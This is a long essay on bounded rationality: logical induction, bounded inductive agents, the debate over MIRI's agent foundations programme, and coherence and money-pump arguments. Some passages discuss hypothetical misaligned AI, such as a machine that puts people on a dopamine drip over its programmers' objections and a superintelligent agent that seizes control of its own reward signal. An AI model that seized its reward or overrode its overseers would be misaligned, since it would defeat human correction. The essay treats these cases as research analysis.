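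An agent that had to solve this equation before every choice would do more work than an ideal one. Ortega and Braun avoid the regress by supposing that the agent searches at random until its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits. An outside observer then uses the equation to describe the results. For example, an agent might draw balls numbered 1 to 10 from an urn, putting each one back and remembering the highest number so far. After 10 draws there is a 65 per cent chance that it has seen the 10, and after 20 draws an 88 per cent chance. The number of draws plays the same role as β, and each extra draw helps less than the one before.

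The agent in this model may choose badly, but it correctly judges the value of whatever it finds. This makes the model a poor fit for the overconfident agent in the contracts example, which always accepts contracts that lose it 40 cents on average. With an even prior and β = 5, the model predicts that the agent declines them 88 per cent of the time. We could replace U with the agent's own mistaken estimates, or give the agent a prior in favour of accepting, but then the model would no longer explain the mistake.

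The model also does not account for how hard a problem is. It treats choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill as requiring the same resources as deciding whether a 500-digit number is prime, provided the priors and the differences in utility are the same. Ortega and Braun leave for future work how the model relates to the time and memory that algorithms need.

### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

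An agent that can't compute a distant digit of π still needs a credence in each possible value. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines good credences for such an agent by imagining a stock market. Every statement in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices each day, and a price of 30 cents represents a credence of 0.3. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another.

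The traders in this market are computer programs that decide each day what to buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. They must run in polynomial time, so the time they need on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit its prices.

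Suppose each day's market includes a new statement that a particular digit of π is 7, and the digits are too far along for any trader to compute in time. If the reasoner keeps pricing these shares at 30 cents, a trader can sell them and wait for the deductive process to reveal the digits. About one in ten will turn out to be 7, so the trader makes an average of 20 cents per share. If it starts small and sells more as its profits come in, it can earn without bound while limiting its risk. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents to satisfy the criterion.

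Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the usual ban on Dutch books so that it applies only to bets that an efficient program could find. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 1/10 to each possible value of a digit it hasn't computed. A bookmaker who had already computed the digit could make money from the agent, but this doesn't violate the new criterion, because no polynomial-time trader has the bookmaker's knowledge. The agent's credences are incoherent under the probability axioms, but the new criterion eventually requires them.

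Traders can also enforce logical relationships before anyone has proved the statements involved. Suppose a program will output a single number, and the reasoner prices "it will output 0" and "it will output 1" at 60 cents each. A trader can profit by selling both shares for a total of $1.20, because at most one of them will pay out $1. If the reasoner keeps making this mistake with new programs, the trader's profits have no limit. So the reasoner has to learn that the two prices shouldn't add up to more than $1, even if running the programs would take far too long.

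Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion and prove that any reasoner that satisfies it has many good properties. Its beliefs become fully coherent in the limit. It learns any pattern in the truth of statements that a polynomial-time program can generate, often long before it could check the statements one by one. It also learns what its own beliefs are without falling into paradox. If a statement amounts to "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents", its price approaches 50 cents, much as the reflective oracle randomises when either definite answer would be wrong.

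This does avoid assuming logical omniscience, but the guarantees concern the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. A reasoner could spend the first trillion days almost certain that 1 + 1 = 3 and still satisfy it, as long as it followed the algorithm afterwards. The criterion therefore can't show that any particular belief held today is unreasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to reason about. They call the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

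A logical inductor doesn't choose actions. Oesterheld and colleagues report that maximising expected utility with its market prices as credences fails because of counterfactuals. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 but never takes the $10. Bets on what would happen if it did are never settled, so no trader can profit by correcting a bad price, and the agent may go on taking the $5. Choosing at random now and then would solve this, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a rational agent should have to randomise.

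### Promises and rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore apply the idea of competing programs directly to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option each time and promises a certain reward for taking it. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions:

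- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it actually gets.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

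Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by expecting no reward and choosing badly, and it could outbid every hypothesis by always expecting the maximum reward.

Their combined effect is clearest in a series of bets on binary digits of π. In each round the agent can take a known sum x, which varies, or the value of a remote digit, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly x. The sum always matches the promise, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must eventually estimate that it will earn at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis will earn about 0.5 on average, more than promised, so the agent must also eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same applies to promises of 0.499 and so on, which pushes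 the estimate up to the larger of x and 0.5. Since the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it has to earn that much, which it can do only by almost always taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known sum when x is above it.

The agent thus learns to take 0.6 over an unpredictable digit, a choice that standard theory couldn't recommend. It also learns to take the $10 bill if it faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, because a hypothesis that recommends the $10 and predicts a reward of $10 is always correct. The agent judges hypotheses only by the rewards it has received, so it doesn't need a theory of what would have happened if it had chosen differently. More generally, if an efficient program can identify an option whose reward is at least a certain amount, a BRIA will eventually receive at least that amount on average.

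The theory also handles a problem that no logically omniscient agent can solve. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew it would take the first option would know that the second was worth 1, and would switch. But if it knew it would take the second, it would know that option was worth nothing. A BRIA finds that it gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, and settles on the first.

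Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one based on an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and none can bid more than its wealth. The winner pays the reward it promised and keeps the reward it gets, so hypotheses that promise too much go broke. Every hypothesis also receives a small regular allowance, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but it does need more. Like AIXI, a BRIA that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time can't itself be one of them.

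The wait for a good hypothesis can be extremely long. In one allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues give as an example, the hypothesis at position i in the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. If the agent already earns 0.5 in every round from a reliable hypothesis near the top of the list, and hypothesis 100 would earn 1 every time, hypothesis 100 still can't win the auction until its savings exceed 0.5, which takes about 10^2171 rounds. If the allowance shrank with the square root of n instead, the wait would be about 6 million rounds, but the agent would also spend more time on bad hypotheses. Both schemes satisfy the theory. The order of the list affects the wait as much as the size of the allowance does, so whoever arranges the list needs some idea of which hypotheses are likely to be good.

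The theory also allows very different behaviour when the agents interact with each other. Two BRIAs that repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma may learn to cooperate, even though each considers only the reward from the current round. But they may also end up defecting almost all the time, and both outcomes are consistent with the criterion.

Because a BRIA considers only the current reward, it ignores how a test might affect its later choices. If it makes a bad bet on a digit of π, it loses one round's reward. It would test a hypothesis that recommends pressing AIXI's red button in the same way, even though pressing the button might reduce every later reward to zero.

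## Did AI safety research assume that its agents would reason correctly?

Garrabrant and his colleagues developed logical induction at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's main theoretical programme, known as agent foundations or highly reliable agent design, looked for a mathematical theory of agency on which to base AI safety. Critics accuse MIRI more often than any other organisation of taking correct reasoning for granted. The accusation takes different forms, and some are much stronger than others. It seems odd to say that MIRI overlooked logical omniscience, since its researchers spent years on the problem.

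### An AI that can't doubt its own conclusions

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues that stories in which a well-meant AI does something terrible don't make sense. In one, programmers tell a superintelligent machine to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a permanent dopamine drip. In another, a machine that has learned to recognise smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smileys. Loosemore quotes an earlier objection from Bill Hibbard, that the second machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

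Loosemore thinks the stories assume a particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. It has symbols with clear meanings, rules for combining them into statements, a degree of truth for each statement, and goals written in the same language. It also has an expected utility function, which it tries to maximise. Such a machine can be uncertain about many things. But once it reaches a conclusion, even that something is 70 per cent likely, it can't consider that its reasoning might have gone wrong. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

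A superintelligence could hardly believe that it always reasons correctly, because it would know that some of its abstract symbols don't refer to anything definite, that its probabilities contain errors, and that updates to its reasoning engine can have unexpected effects. It would also know that, like every real machine and unlike an ideal agent, it has to cut its searches short, so some of its conclusions depend on exactly where it stopped.

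To support his claim that the stories rely on the doctrine, Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the machine that its reasoning engine can make mistakes and that the dopamine plan is one of them. He argues that the story can continue only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.

Defenders of the stories accept that the machine wouldn't care, but they attribute this to its goal. Suppose its utility function measures only how closely people's brain chemistry matches a sample labelled "happy". The drip has an expected utility of 90, and a pleasant ordinary society has 60. When the programmers protest, the machine raises its credence that they never wanted the drip from 0.5 to 0.99, which is a sensible response to the evidence. But the utility function doesn't depend on what the programmers wanted, so the scores stay at 90 and 60. If it had valued the drip at 90 only if the programmers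 wanted it, and at zero otherwise, the protest would have cut the drip's expected utility from 45 to 0.9.

The machine reasons equally well in both cases, so the reply succeeds against the doctrine as Loosemore defined it. When readers pressed him, he said he had meant something closer to a machine that sees how foolish its plan is but has to carry it out anyway, which "infallibility" describes poorly.

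The stories do assume that the machine reasons very well about how to achieve its goal, since it has to get hold of the drug and overcome everyone who objects. But a superintelligent machine can do this by definition, and a claim about what such a machine would do doesn't imply that anyone will build one.

Loosemore also proposes a safeguard, a part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they meant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had considered this and replied that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before asking. Yudkowsky seems to have in mind a machine that treats approval as a quantity to maximise, which could score very well by rewiring brains, while Loosemore seems to mean one that needs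 approval before it does anything, including the rewiring.

MIRI's researchers wanted a machine of roughly the kind Loosemore describes, but they didn't expect to get one automatically. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They ask for agents that reason as if they were "incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways", and list how to design them as an open problem. They argue that making an agent unsure of its values isn't enough, because it would still have a reason to protect its method of learning them, even if the method was faulty.

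The nearest thing to the doctrine in MIRI's own mathematics leads to a contradiction. An agent about to build a smarter successor might want to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that the successor reasons the same way, and that the successor's reasoning must therefore be sound too. This argument fails if the agent reasons in formal logic. An agent that trusted all of its own proofs would have to accept the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble with the $5 and $10 bills, a system that can prove this statement can also prove that 0 = 1, so its proofs cannot be trusted. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle, and they wanted some other way for an agent to become highly confident in its successors.

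### Is good reasoning like momentum or like fitness?

Other critics doubt that a compact theory can describe good reasoning, though they don't think MIRI's agents are supposed to be infallible. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, attribute this view to Paul Christiano, citing a 2017 summary by Jessica Taylor. Christiano and Taylor had worked with Fallenstein on reflective oracles, so they knew the research well. According to Taylor, Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be "messy", as they are in biology. Biology has a few large principles, such as evolution, and an enormous number of details that no short formula captures.

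The history of AI gives this view some support. Researchers have often tried to work out how people do something and program a neat version of it, and systems that learned from data have often done better. Taylor also gives MIRI's answer, which is that a neural network that learns to predict which mathematical statements are true is dealing with logical uncertainty somehow, but its designers still don't understand how anyone should deal with it. That doesn't matter if they only want good predictions, because they can test the network on statements that mathematicians have already settled. But the results don't explain why the network will go on working when nobody can check its answers.

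The two sides were closer than this makes them sound. According to Taylor, both thought that simple rules of reasoning can carry over to questions where nobody can check the answer, as when astronomers draw conclusions about distant galaxies. Christiano also favoured theoretical work on how this happens, though he would have approached it differently.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked whether rationality is more like momentum or more like biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but biologists can't write a short equation for a beetle's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on the whole animal and its environment. Ngo called the view that rationality resembles momentum "realism about rationality". He thought this view made several other ideas seem natural, such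 as that there is one ideal decision theory, or that there is one correct credence given any body of evidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, replied that he thought rationality was closer to biological fitness. Biologists learned a great deal from the theory of evolution even though they can't calculate a beetle's fitness, and he wanted a similarly informative theory of agents. Rice and Manheim quote an earlier remark of his, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world", which is hard to reconcile with realism about rationality.

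Ngo later narrowed his objection to the method, doubting that the limit of perfect reasoning is a good place to study intelligence. He argued by analogy that it isn't clear what a perfectly fit animal would be (would it live for ever, or have infinitely many offspring?), or that anyone could have discovered evolution by thinking about one. Demski partly agreed. He described MIRI's approach as starting with idealised rationality and trying to drag it down to earth, and gave logical induction as an example of progress.

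I think that example supports both of them. Logical induction removes logical omniscience, the assumption critics complained about most, but it is still far from anything a programmer could use.

Rohin Shah's worry is about engineering. He expects that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to support more than one further level of theory or machinery. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels on it. In their example from economics, a precise theory of individual preferences would lead to a theory of markets, and from there to theories of inflation and recessions. Small errors add up along the way. If each of four steps is right 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right only 41 per cent of the time. Shah compares the choice of research to finding out how antidepressants work, where he thinks it is better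 to study what happens when an animal takes one than to study what makes animals fit.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had funded MIRI, had to judge how much funding this research deserved. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory descriptions of how an AI should reason, but he put the chance that agent foundations would apply to advanced AI at about 25 per cent. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone to design or repair a real system. As Rice and Manheim quote him, AIXI and Solomonoff induction "don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems". He also feared that such a theory would take too much computation to use directly, and that approximations would lose its attractive properties. AIXItl, which can discard an excellent chess program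 for lack of a proof, suggests that this fear was reasonable.

Dewey thought that a mature theory of agency had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping to make advanced AI safe if hardly anyone did other safety research. Allowing for other research lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent. These were informed guesses, and he expected to be wrong about some of the details. He still wanted to fund some of the work, partly because few other people were likely to do it.

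Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied that the research was meant to help people understand the first very capable systems in general, not to fix particular faults one at a time. A better understanding of counterfactuals, for example, should add to that general understanding and so help people deal with many faults, including unforeseen ones. He compared early design mistakes to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. This is a good reason to want the right theory early, but it doesn't resolve Dewey's doubt about whether the theory would apply to the machines that people actually build.

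### What MIRI said it was doing

MIRI did notice the problem of logical omniscience, contrary to the claim that it failed to. In 2014, the same year as Loosemore's paper, Soares and Fallenstein described a box with one chute where a ball goes in and two where it might come out. An elaborate machine inside sends the ball to one of the two exits. Standard probability theory allows a reasoner to be unsure which machine is in the box, but it assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out, however complicated the machine is. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that game theory and Bayesian networks make the same assumption, and that almost all practical reasoning violates it.

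Soares and Fallenstein justify starting with an ideal by using an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton that was then on tour. Poe argued that it couldn't be a machine, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching the tree of possible moves and working backwards. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their short cuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for general intelligence.

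MIRI's researchers wanted to understand what problem an advanced AI is supposed to solve, and why a particular system can be expected to solve it. They thought theorists could start on the first question straight away, but that the second would have to wait until practical systems existed. Critics say the research doesn't explain how a real machine gets from its beliefs to the right conclusion. Much of that explanation belongs to the second question, so MIRI postponed a large part of the reasoning problem rather than assuming it had been solved.

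Postponing it was a gamble on what the practical systems would be like. Since language models became the leading form of AI, critics have argued that the gamble failed, because agent foundations relied on three assumptions:

- An AI's way of making decisions is separate from its picture of the world, so that one could in principle be connected to a different version of the other.
- The way of making decisions is much shorter to describe than the picture of the world, and people can understand it.
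- As AI systems become more powerful, their decisions approach those of an ideal decision theory that people can also write down briefly.

In a language model, a single network contains both the knowledge and whatever makes the decisions. The model learns concepts such as "cause" and "hypothesis" in training, and they are tangled up with everything else it learns. Nobody can extract the part that makes decisions and use it in another model.

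This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to build a language model's successor from separate, readable parts. It matters less for decision theory as a description of behaviour, because Savage's theorem derives credences and utilities from an agent's preferences and doesn't require them to be stored separately, or stored at all. The second assumption also needs some care, because the designers of a language model understand its fairly short training procedure but can infer very little from it about what the trained model will prefer. A defender of MIRI could say that it hoped for a learning method whose results people could also read. The third assumption is a prediction about systems more capable than today's, so looking inside present models can't settle it.

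### Was there ever a blueprint?

Some of MIRI's defenders deny that it meant to build ideally rational agents. In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger explains that MIRI was studying a group of puzzles, including counterfactuals and coordination, that showed how poorly anyone understood good reasoning. Its aim wasn't to make sure that future AI systems would be "decision-theoretic". In a later description that Rice and Manheim quote, he says that the research tries to remove simplifying assumptions from models of agents. His first example is the assumption that an agent knows every deductive consequence of its beliefs.

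Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on embedded versions of AIXI, had a different impression. In *Modeling versus Implementation* (2025), he wrote that MIRI had intended to build "principled glass-box agents based on Bayesian decision theory", meaning agents whose workings people could inspect and understand. David Manheim replied that this was "not just misleading, but wrong". He said that building reliable agents was a distant goal, much as a teenager studying physics might hope to build rockets one day. According to Manheim, MIRI's researchers knew that they didn't know enough to start, and weren't sure that Bayesian decision theory would turn out to be the right basis.

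Manheim is right about the 2014 agenda, which consists mostly of open problems. Still, it seems that some people at MIRI hoped to build an agent from a theory, but that none of them thought they had such a theory yet. Rice and Manheim themselves cite Demski, who expected that people would eventually know enough to construct an agent from scratch. They also quote Yudkowsky's 2006 remark that success in AI would take enough mastery of rationality to build a working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands.

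The more useful question is what the theory was for, and Rice and Manheim found that its supporters had given four different answers:

- *Incidental utility*: the research teaches us something useful for AI safety, whether or not other research would teach us more.
- *Deconfusion*: people have to become less confused about minds and agency before they can make advanced AI safe, even if they never arrive at a precise theory.
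- *Precise specification*: the research will produce a theory exact enough to build an advanced AI that people understand.
- *Prediction*: the research will produce a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced agent will do, however its designers built it.

Precise specification needs a theory that lets us understand and predict at least one advanced AI system well enough to be satisfied with it, while prediction needs a theory that lets us do this for all advanced systems.

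The criticism that AI safety research assumed correct reasoning does little to undermine the incidental utility of idealised models. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. A model can be useful for that even if its agents are logically omniscient. Dai gave up decision theory for a different reason, which was that it might help people build powerful AI sooner.

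Deconfusion also survives, because the limits of reasoning are among the things researchers were trying to understand. Two other objections are harder for its supporters to answer. Shah thinks an imprecise theory is too many steps away from a safe machine to help. Ngo points out that studying machine learning or human psychology also makes people less confused about minds, and may do so faster. Neither objection shows that the research is worthless. But Rice and Manheim describe deconfusion as the claim that alignment is hopeless without this kind of work, and Ngo's point is enough to cast doubt on that.

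The accusation is most damaging to attempts to specify an agent precisely. Anyone who builds an agent from a theory has to supply the reasoning, because a machine can't run on a description of the right answer. Christiano and Shah doubt that a precise theory of reasoning exists, and Dewey doubts that one would be practical to use. None of them has proved this, but even after the work on AIXI, logical induction and bounded optimality, nobody has a theory that both specifies how to reason well and runs on a real computer at a useful speed.

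Prediction has a different problem because it has to cover agents that reason badly, such as the overconfident agent in the contracts example. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the case for prediction, though some critics seemed to have it in mind. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher outside MIRI, defends it. He compares the theory he wants with statistical mechanics. Quantum mechanics already determines how a gas behaves, but without statistical mechanics nobody could work out much of interest from it.

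The comparison with a gas is attractive, but an agent's mistakes may not average out the way differences between molecules mostly do. That averaging is why physicists can ignore what individual molecules are doing. If an agent overestimates its chances on every contract, a hundred contracts multiply the loss by a hundred. A theory like Wentworth's would have to include the mistakes that persist.

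According to Rice and Manheim, agent foundations is a top priority only if AI safety matters, research on the safety of machine learning looks unpromising, and at least one of deconfusion, precise specification and prediction works. A critic who refutes the blueprint therefore still has two more cases to answer, but doesn't need to answer any of the three if they can show that researchers can make trained systems safe by studying them directly.

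### Modelling a superintelligence

Wyeth uses ideal agents as models of very intelligent agents, which doesn't require anyone to build them. AIXI is uncertain about the world but has unlimited computation, and he considers it a roughly suitable model of an agent much smarter than everything it has to deal with. He concludes from this model that a very intelligent agent that pursues a reward signal will probably seize control of the signal. He thinks reflective oracles are a better model for agents of similar intelligence who have to reason about one another. He doesn't regard either as the true theory of agency, and he isn't sure there is one that applies in every context.

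In this use, perfect reasoning is an explicit assumption about how capable the agent is. Wyeth is fairly comfortable using such models to show that a safety plan won't work, but much more cautious about using them to show that one will, because a powerful agent may find the one place where the model differs from reality.

I'd go further than he does, because a plan that works for an ideal agent can also fail with a limited one. Suppose a laboratory protects the reward signal with a password that would take a million years to guess. AIXI, which has unlimited computation, might guess it at once, so the plan fails in the model, but it could work for a long time against a real machine. Now suppose the laboratory tells the machine to stop whenever its plan would hurt someone. An ideal agent stops every time the evidence shows that harm is likely, but a real one may not notice that two steps of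 its plan are dangerous in combination. Treating a limited reasoner as an unlimited one makes us too worried in the first case and too relaxed in the second.

A reader of Wyeth's post suggested a spectrum of how closely the theory matches the real AI. At one end, researchers prove theorems about the exact program that runs in the AI. Next, they prove theorems about a theoretically feasible algorithm that the real program closely follows. Further along, the theory only inspired the program, which relies mostly on untested rules of thumb. AIXI is at the far end, where researchers have to argue that real systems will share some of its properties despite working quite differently. The reader recommended staying as close to the first end as possible for safety, but saw some value in the far end, for example for showing how things could go wrong. Wyeth agreed, though he thought it unrealistic to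 expect anything better than the last two.

### After MIRI's programme

By its own account, MIRI began with the belief that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and turned to the alignment problem in about 2003 after Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013. MIRI (2024) reports that it began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began moving into communications and governance in 2023. It now tries to persuade policymakers and the public that the situation is dire. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) reports that MIRI eliminated the agent foundations team as part of this change. Garrabrant and others left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers.

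Manheim's explanation is that the work was very slow, and that as systems based on language models improved, MIRI's researchers stopped believing they could finish in time. The critics were partly right, since developers did produce very capable AI by training large networks, without needing a theory of rational agency. But Soares and Fallenstein had already written in 2014 that people might build generally intelligent systems before they understood reliable reasoning, and they considered this risky. The success of language models therefore shows that the theory wasn't necessary for capability, but leaves open whether it was necessary for safety.

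The research continues on a smaller scale. Wyeth says Demski and Vanessa Kosoy still hope to turn their theories into working programs. The Google DeepMind report of June 2026 still uses AIXI as a theoretical endpoint. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025) describes the mission of Dovetail, a research group that uses foundational mathematics to study the nature of AI agents.

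These researchers don't agree about whether they need experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) says he reads mathematics books, paces around and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed an experiment next. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to create just to study them. He doesn't think existing models show the behaviour he is interested in. He compares his work to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing developed in 1936 by thinking about what computing is.

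A commenter on the post objects that a theory of partly rational agents can already be tested on two kinds, people and current AI models. If the theory explains nothing about either, the commenter asks, why should anyone expect it to apply to the first really powerful AI? The commenter also thinks computation may be an unusually tidy subject, and that most intuitive ideas never get such a neat definition. Another commenter replies with important ideas that began as pure thought, including Galileo's thought experiments and Einstein's work on simultaneity. The first commenter answers that physicists later tested those ideas, and corrected or abandoned the ones that failed.

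The objection seems right to me, at least for the question this research most needs to answer, which is how far a given system behaves like an agent at all. A proof can show what follows if a system has credences, a utility function and a decision rule, but not that a particular network has them. Some researchers now accept this. *My research agenda in agent foundations* asks how to tell whether a machine learning system is, or contains, an optimiser or an agent, partly for use in safety tests on real systems. The definition of an optimiser or agent could come from mathematics, but researchers would then have to try it on a trained network.

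## Must a more capable system behave more like an ideal agent?

Researchers would have less need to test trained networks one by one if greater capability always brought a system closer to the ideal agent. Many people in AI safety have argued that it does. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the claim to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro on self-improving AI. The argument has four steps:

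1. Other agents, or just circumstances, can exploit an agent whose preferences are incoherent.
2. An exploited agent loses money, energy or time that it could have used for its goals.
3. Training penalises these losses, and an agent clever enough to notice them will correct itself.
4. A sufficiently capable agent will therefore have coherent preferences and behave as if it maximised expected utility.

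People often draw alarming conclusions from the last step. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* disputes three of them: that such an agent would accept no moral rules as limits on its plans, would care about the whole long-term future, and would always want more resources.

### Paying three dollars to stand still

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers it B in exchange for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1. The agent accepts all three offers and ends with C again, $3 poorer. If it began with $300, a hundred cycles would bankrupt it. This is called a money pump, and a similar loss can occur without a trader. A cleaning robot that prefers the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the garage and the garage to the kitchen could drive in circles until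 its battery ran out.

The pump works only on an agent that can't foresee the trader's offers. Suppose the agent knows that the trader will make these three offers in order and leave at the first refusal. It can then work backwards from the last offer. If it held A, it would pay for C, so swapping B for A would leave it holding C and $3 poorer. It would rather keep B, so it will refuse the second offer. The first offer is therefore just a purchase of B for $1, which it accepts. The agent's preferences are still circular, but it gets something it prefers to what it had, and the trader earns $1 instead of $3.

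Philosophers have designed more careful arguments. A 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson, which Thornley discusses, gives a money-pump argument for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But any such argument depends on an assumption about how the agent plans. Thornley points out that if an agent doesn't know which trades are coming, or can't reason backwards from them, its losses may come from poor knowledge or reasoning rather than bad preferences. So the case for coherence itself depends on assuming that the agent reasons correctly.

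### How strong is the pressure?

Training could still remove circular preferences if they did enough harm, but a cycle does no harm until something offers the agent the right series of swaps. Suppose a trading program loses $3 a year to a cycle and $30,000 a year by misjudging prices. Training that rewards profit will mostly improve its judgement of prices, and may never affect the cycle. Removing a cycle can also have a drawback if, as Tversky suggested, the method that produces it saves effort.

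Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a modest version of the claim, that there is a force towards behaviour that consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, which Grace calls goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that there is some pressure towards coherence, other things being equal, but allows that it may often be too weak to matter. This pressure also applies only to things that have preferences.

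Even strong pressure to become coherent wouldn't determine what the agent ends up wanting. It can break its cycle by dropping any one of its three preferences. If it stops preferring C to A, it ranks A highest. If it stops preferring A to B, it ranks B highest, and if it stops preferring B to C, it ranks C highest. Knowing only that the agent would become coherent therefore isn't enough to predict which option it would pursue.

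### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah has a more basic objection to the conclusion that capable systems will maximise expected utility. He argues that every system already does. Whatever a system does, it maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history of its behaviour and 0 to every other possible history. Even the agent that paid $3 to get C back counts as a perfect maximiser, because a utility function can give its highest score to exactly that series of trades.

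A system that makes ten yes-or-no choices can produce 1,024 different histories. Shah's construction provides a utility function for each history, so the prediction that the system will maximise some utility function doesn't rule out any of them. The prediction rules out histories only if we limit what the function can depend on. Suppose utility depends only on which object the agent holds at the end and how much money it has left, and more money is better. Then going round the cycle can't be optimal, because the agent ends with the same object and less money. The theorems don't supply this limit, so it has to come from facts about what people train systems to do or how training works.

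*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but objects that if modelling a system as an expected utility maximiser is a good idea, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed. "It wants to win" is a very short description that helps to predict thousands of a chess program's moves. But the utility function for a robot that only twitches is just a list of its twitches, which nobody could write down without watching the robot first. We can therefore test the claim by checking whether a short utility function predicts what a system does next. However, the reply starts with systems that the model already fits, so it can't show that greater capability will produce more of them.

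A utility function can include limits on behaviour and still be useful. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* describes a trading agent that copies a pure profit-maximiser whenever the maximiser's trade would be legal, and otherwise makes no trade. This agent also maximises a utility function, but one that depends on its actions as well as its profits. It still has to judge correctly which trades are legal, and the utility function doesn't help with that. Present chess programs have a different kind of limit. They play far better than any human, but they consider only legal moves and never try to hack their opponent's computer.

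The disagreement then becomes a practical one about which agents people will train and use, and money pumps have little to do with it. Daily profits are much easier to score than legality, because courts are slow. One way round this is to train an unrestricted agent first, then train another to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. The post's guess is that this might double the cost of training. Developers may think that worth paying for an agent they can trust with sensitive systems, unless they are racing each other.

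### An egg and a wedding album

Thornley rejects the first step of the argument, claiming that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems aren't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only an agent's credences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, comes closer. It shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some suitable set of credences if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

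Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend. Suppose Ruth can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, she would choose the egg once a dollar was added to it. If the dollar makes no difference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. She may still choose one when she has to, but that doesn't show she values them equally.

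There is a money pump for people like Ruth. If she starts with the egg and a dollar, she might swap both for the album, and later swap the album for the egg alone. She hasn't acted against any preference, but she has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

Unlike the agent that went from C to B to A, Ruth never positively wants to make the swaps. She can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, this rule forbids her to accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. She doesn't have to decide how much the album is worth in dollars.

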